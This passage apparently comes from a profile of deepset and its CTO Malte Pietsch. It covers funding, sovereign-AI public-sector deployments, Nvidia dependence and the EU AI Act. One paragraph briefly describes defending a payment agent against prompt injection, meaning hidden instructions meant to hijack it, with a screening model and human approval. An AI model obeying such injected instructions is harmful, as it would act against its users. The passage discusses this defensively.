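The round is usually called a Series B, but deepset's announcement does not use the term, although it calls the previous round a Series A. Tech.eu's funding database lists this one as "Other". The date, amount and investors are the same everywhere.

deepset does not appear to have raised money since. Tech.eu listed no later round in June 2026, although its list is incomplete and leaves out the pre-seed round as well. The company's own announcements from November 2026 are about partnerships and contracts. More than three years without a new round could mean that customers now cover the costs, but it doesn't have to. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, $30 million pays a staff of 70 for over four years, even with no revenue at all.

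### What Pietsch would do again

Pietsch's main advice on fundraising is to choose investors for their fit rather than the valuation they offer. The valuation is the price an investor puts on the company, and it determines how much of the company the founders give up. An investor who puts in $14 million gets 20 percent of a company worth $70 million after the investment, but 28 percent of one worth $50 million. Pietsch says deepset turned down higher valuations in some rounds because the founders didn't have a good feeling about the investor or couldn't see how the partnership would help them. This felt odd at the time, but he now thinks it was right.

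He names no rejected investors and no prices, so it is impossible to say what this cost the founders. Some evidence suggests they chose well. System.One and Lunar Ventures invested again in both later rounds, and GV and Harpoon Ventures did so in 2023. Investors tend not to reinvest if they have lost confidence in a company or fallen out with its founders.

He would also hire salespeople earlier next time. deepset's first professional salesperson joined about two months after its biggest round and eighteen months after deepset Cloud went on sale as a beta. Pietsch says that handing over sales was a relief and that the hard part was finding someone to lead it, which took longer than expected. Because of the delay, deepset probably missed some of the business on offer after ChatGPT's release.

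## His role as CTO today, public-sector work and the EU AI Act

Pietsch was still deepset's CTO in August 2026, eight years after he helped found the company. The most recent dated source confirming this is AI Engineer's profile *deepset GmbH*, which its editors last checked against company sources on 27 August. deepset's leadership page also lists him as CTO, and he and Rusic are the only founders on it.

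Neither page describes his duties. The leadership page also lists four vice-presidents, for marketing and developer relations, staff, finance, and sales. None has an engineering post, so Pietsch presumably runs engineering himself.

The company is still small, though it grew from 50 employees in 2023 to more than 70 by March 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on deepset. Many of its customers are far larger. deepset says an assistant at Bosch serves more than 600 consultants across more than 120 plants.

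In 2025 Pietsch gave a radio interview about the EU's AI Act and was among the speakers at AI_dev Europe. In 2026 other people at deepset explained its public-sector business. Rusic spoke for the company when it announced a partnership with the hardware maker HPE in June, and again in an interview for Materna's magazine in November. As CTO, Pietsch is responsible for the technology, but the company's claims about it should not count as his own.

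### What deepset means by sovereign AI

deepset now sells most of its public-sector work as "sovereign AI". Bilge Yücel, a developer relations engineer at the company, explained the term in a conference talk, published as AI Engineer's *What Breaks When You Build AI Under Sovereignty Constraints* (2026). She defined it as an organisation's ability to design, deploy and operate AI systems "on its own terms", and divided it into four areas.

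| Area | What the organisation should control | How it can lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where it stores and processes data, and who can see them | Its database is in Europe, but its software sends the documents to an embedding service in Virginia |
| Models | Which model it runs, and when to change it | Its application works with only one provider, which then raises the price |
| Infrastructure | Where the computing happens | A company with headquarters in the US runs the service, even if the servers are in Europe |
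| Operations | Who updates the system, traces its actions and handles faults | Its staff cannot deal with a failure without calling the vendor |

The American example refers to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from companies subject to US jurisdiction, wherever the data are stored. Yücel made the law sound broader than it is. According to AI Engineer's written version of the talk, the act does not give American companies or officials unrestricted access. The written version also corrects her claim that European data protection law requires citizens' data to stay in Europe, because the law allows transfers abroad with suitable safeguards.

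Yücel called sovereignty a spectrum. A hospital or bank may need an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, while a startup may be fine with an ordinary cloud service. This is sensible because more control requires more work and hardware. An organisation that replaces a hosted model with a local one has to revise its prompts, test everything again and run its own servers. If some of its data must move to another country, its software has to either search two databases or choose which one to query. Haystack's interchangeable components make the switch easier, but the organisation still needs enough graphics processors.

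One of Yücel's examples was an agent that finds outstanding payment requests and puts them in a PDF report. A separate model first checks the user's request for prompt injection, hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Another check looks for sensitive information in the finished answer. The agent must ask a person for approval every time it submits a payment request, but only once for listing requests. The approval rule is the stronger protection because a screening model will miss some attacks.

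### The European Commission's platform

AI@EC is the European Commission's platform for building AI applications across its departments. deepset announced in July 2026 that AI@EC was the first deployment of a joint model with NTT DATA, a Japanese IT services group. deepset supplies the software, which runs on infrastructure the customer controls. NTT DATA helps departments take an idea from first proposal to working application. The Commission's digital department, DIGIT, coordinates demand and sets standards.

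The arrangement addresses the stalled trials that Pietsch described to De Feo in 2020. Six years later, deepset still says its customers have many pilots and few production systems. A shared platform should help, because a department can start with software that already has access controls and monitoring. But the Commission relies on DIGIT to judge whether an application is worth building, which the platform can't do.

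According to AI Engineer, deepset reported that 68 people in 29 departments were building on AI@EC, with 316 pipelines in staging or production, or about eleven per department. Use has therefore spread beyond a single team, but the number of officials who rely on the results is less clear, because the total includes pipelines still in staging, the last test environment before release. One application can also need several pipelines, for example one to prepare documents and another to answer questions.

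### The Borken pilot

A pilot in the district of Borken, a much smaller customer on Germany's border with the Netherlands, cut the time needed for an entire application process by around 20 percent, deepset reported in November 2026. Materna integrates and operates such systems, and the two companies say other administrative processes can reuse the AI components.

The time saved across the whole process is more informative than the time saved on a single step. Suppose an application takes ten hours of work, including four spent reading and checking documents. Software that halves that time reduces the total by only 20 percent, because the remaining work, such as phoning applicants and making the decision, takes as long as before.

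The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pilot and from the companies selling the system. A percentage alone does not show whether clerks spent less time working or applicants waited less. It also leaves out mistakes, which matter a great deal when an office decides what people are entitled to.

deepset's answer to mistakes is to show clerks the sources behind each result so that they can check it. The company has also fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to compare generated sentences with the source documents, according to AI Engineer. The model separates claims that the documents support from those they contradict or do not support. Small transformers of the kind Pietsch worked on in 2019 are therefore still useful at deepset.

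Materna also helps deepset reach customers, because a company of about 70 people cannot send a team to every district office in Germany. In October 2026 deepset made its platform available on STACKIT, the cloud service of the retail group that owns Lidl. A month later deepset joined a framework contract that makes it easier for public IT providers to order AI projects from a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini, though it does not guarantee any orders.

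These partners can take on much of the customisation each customer needs. deepset still sells such work itself, and in October 2026 began offering custom models for government, defence and industry.

### Classified information and self-improving agents

deepset's work with the security company secunet and the American software company Red Hat is at an earlier stage. On 26 October 2026 the three announced that they were developing a cloud service with AI for organisations that handle classified information.

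secunet already has a cloud for such customers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has approved the security components of secunet's *SINA Cloud* for information classified up to SECRET, the second-highest German level. SysEleven, a secunet subsidiary, has been preparing Red Hat's software to run on it. That would make SINA Cloud an obvious basis for the new service, but deepset's summary of the project does not name it. An approval for the cloud's security components would not automatically cover an AI application running on top of them either.

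If a retriever searches all the files and passes a secret paragraph to the language model, the model may summarise it for someone who isn't allowed to read it. The system therefore has to check each user's permissions before it retrieves anything. Filtering the finished answer is less reliable, because secret information is harder to recognise once the model has reworded it.

Some of these customers keep their systems air-gapped, so their agents cannot call a model on the internet. On 21 October 2026 deepset published a reference architecture for "self-improving" agents in such environments. This blueprint specifies the components, which include Nvidia's open models and software, and how to connect them.

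deepset's short description does not specify how the agents improve, but the usual methods start with records of earlier work. Suppose an agent forwards incoming reports and sends one in five to the wrong department. Staff correct the errors, and the organisation uses the corrections to rewrite the agent's instructions or fine-tune its model. It then tests the new version on reports whose correct destination it already knows, and keeps it only if it does better than the old one.

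All of this can happen without an outside connection if the organisation has a copy of the model that it can run and train. This is possible with open models but not with models available only through their developers' servers. Fine-tuning can also save money, because a small model trained for one job may replace a larger one. On the same day, deepset announced a service for reducing the cost of agents.

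Self-improving agents make one part of sovereignty harder to achieve. Yücel said that organisations should manage updates in a controlled, auditable way, which is difficult if an agent keeps changing. An agent that learns from bad feedback could get worse without anyone noticing, as one of Pietsch's models did early in his career. A cautious organisation would have a person approve each new version and keep the old one available.

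### The dependence on Nvidia

The obvious objection is that a European system for keeping control depends on an American company, Nvidia, for both chips and software. The on-premises design that deepset announced in June 2025 runs on Nvidia's Blackwell processors and uses Nvidia's software for retrieving information, filtering unsafe requests and answers, evaluating results and running models. Nvidia lists deepset among the regional software companies integrating its design for what it calls AI factories. Two of deepset's other partners, HPE and Red Hat, are also American.

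Germany faces the same problem. On 19 October 2026, two days before deepset presented its new architecture, the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of the company's chips to the country. In a set of expert comments, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) called such a partnership sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe had the best chance of catching up in specific applications of AI, which is roughly what deepset sells.

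When deepset introduced an earlier design based on Nvidia's software in March 2025, it promised customers data security and "operational control over AI workflows". Although deepset was not responding to the objection, the promise suggests it would answer that sovereignty depends on who controls a system in use, and that a customer can control a system without having made all its parts. Yücel's definition similarly covers where the computing happens but not who makes the processors.

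This is a fair answer about data. A company that sells a processor does not hold the files its customer processes on it, so the CLOUD Act is a much smaller worry than with an American cloud service. An air-gapped system would also keep running if Nvidia stopped doing business with its owner, who could replace an Nvidia model with a French one.

deepset's offering gives public bodies more control over their data and applications, but does little to make Europe independent in hardware. Customers still depend on suppliers for new processors when they expand or old ones fail, and for software security updates. If they have built retrieval, filtering and evaluation around Nvidia's products, they would have to replace and retest several parts at once to switch suppliers. A careful buyer would ask to see the system working on another manufacturer's chips.

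### Pietsch and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its first provisions, which took effect on 2 February 2025, banned certain uses, such as social scoring, and required organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Four days later, deepset posted a notice of Pietsch's interview with the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk. deepset's *The European AI Act* (2025) gives the topic as what the law means for European AI companies, but it does not report what he said or show whether he supports the law.

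He had good reason to be interested, because the Act treats open-source software differently from paid products. It exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules, which apply, for example, to systems that talk to people or generate images. Developers of open-source general-purpose models also have fewer documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

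Haystack is a toolkit, so most duties under the Act would fall on whoever uses it to build a system and puts that system into service. However, the Act's preamble excludes components from the open-source exceptions if the supplier makes money from them, including through technical support or a related software platform, and deepset sells both. The Haystack Enterprise Platform is a paid product, so it clearly cannot rely on the exceptions, but it is arguable whether the free framework can.

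For public bodies, how a system is used matters more than whether it is open source. A system that assesses whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits is generally high-risk, even if all its code is open. One that only does a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting the documents in an application, may not count as high-risk. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

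An air-gapped system still needs the documentation and human oversight that the AI Act requires, as AI Engineer's written version of Yücel's talk points out. It can also treat an applicant unfairly, so Yücel made compliance sound too easy in her talk when she described such a system as safe under the Act.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as assessing benefit claims. The high-risk rules affect deepset more than the fines do, because it mostly builds on other companies' models and sells to the kind of authorities that make such decisions.

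Pietsch's best-documented warnings about AI concern invented answers and unnoticed failures. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take precautions much like those he recommends, including testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards.
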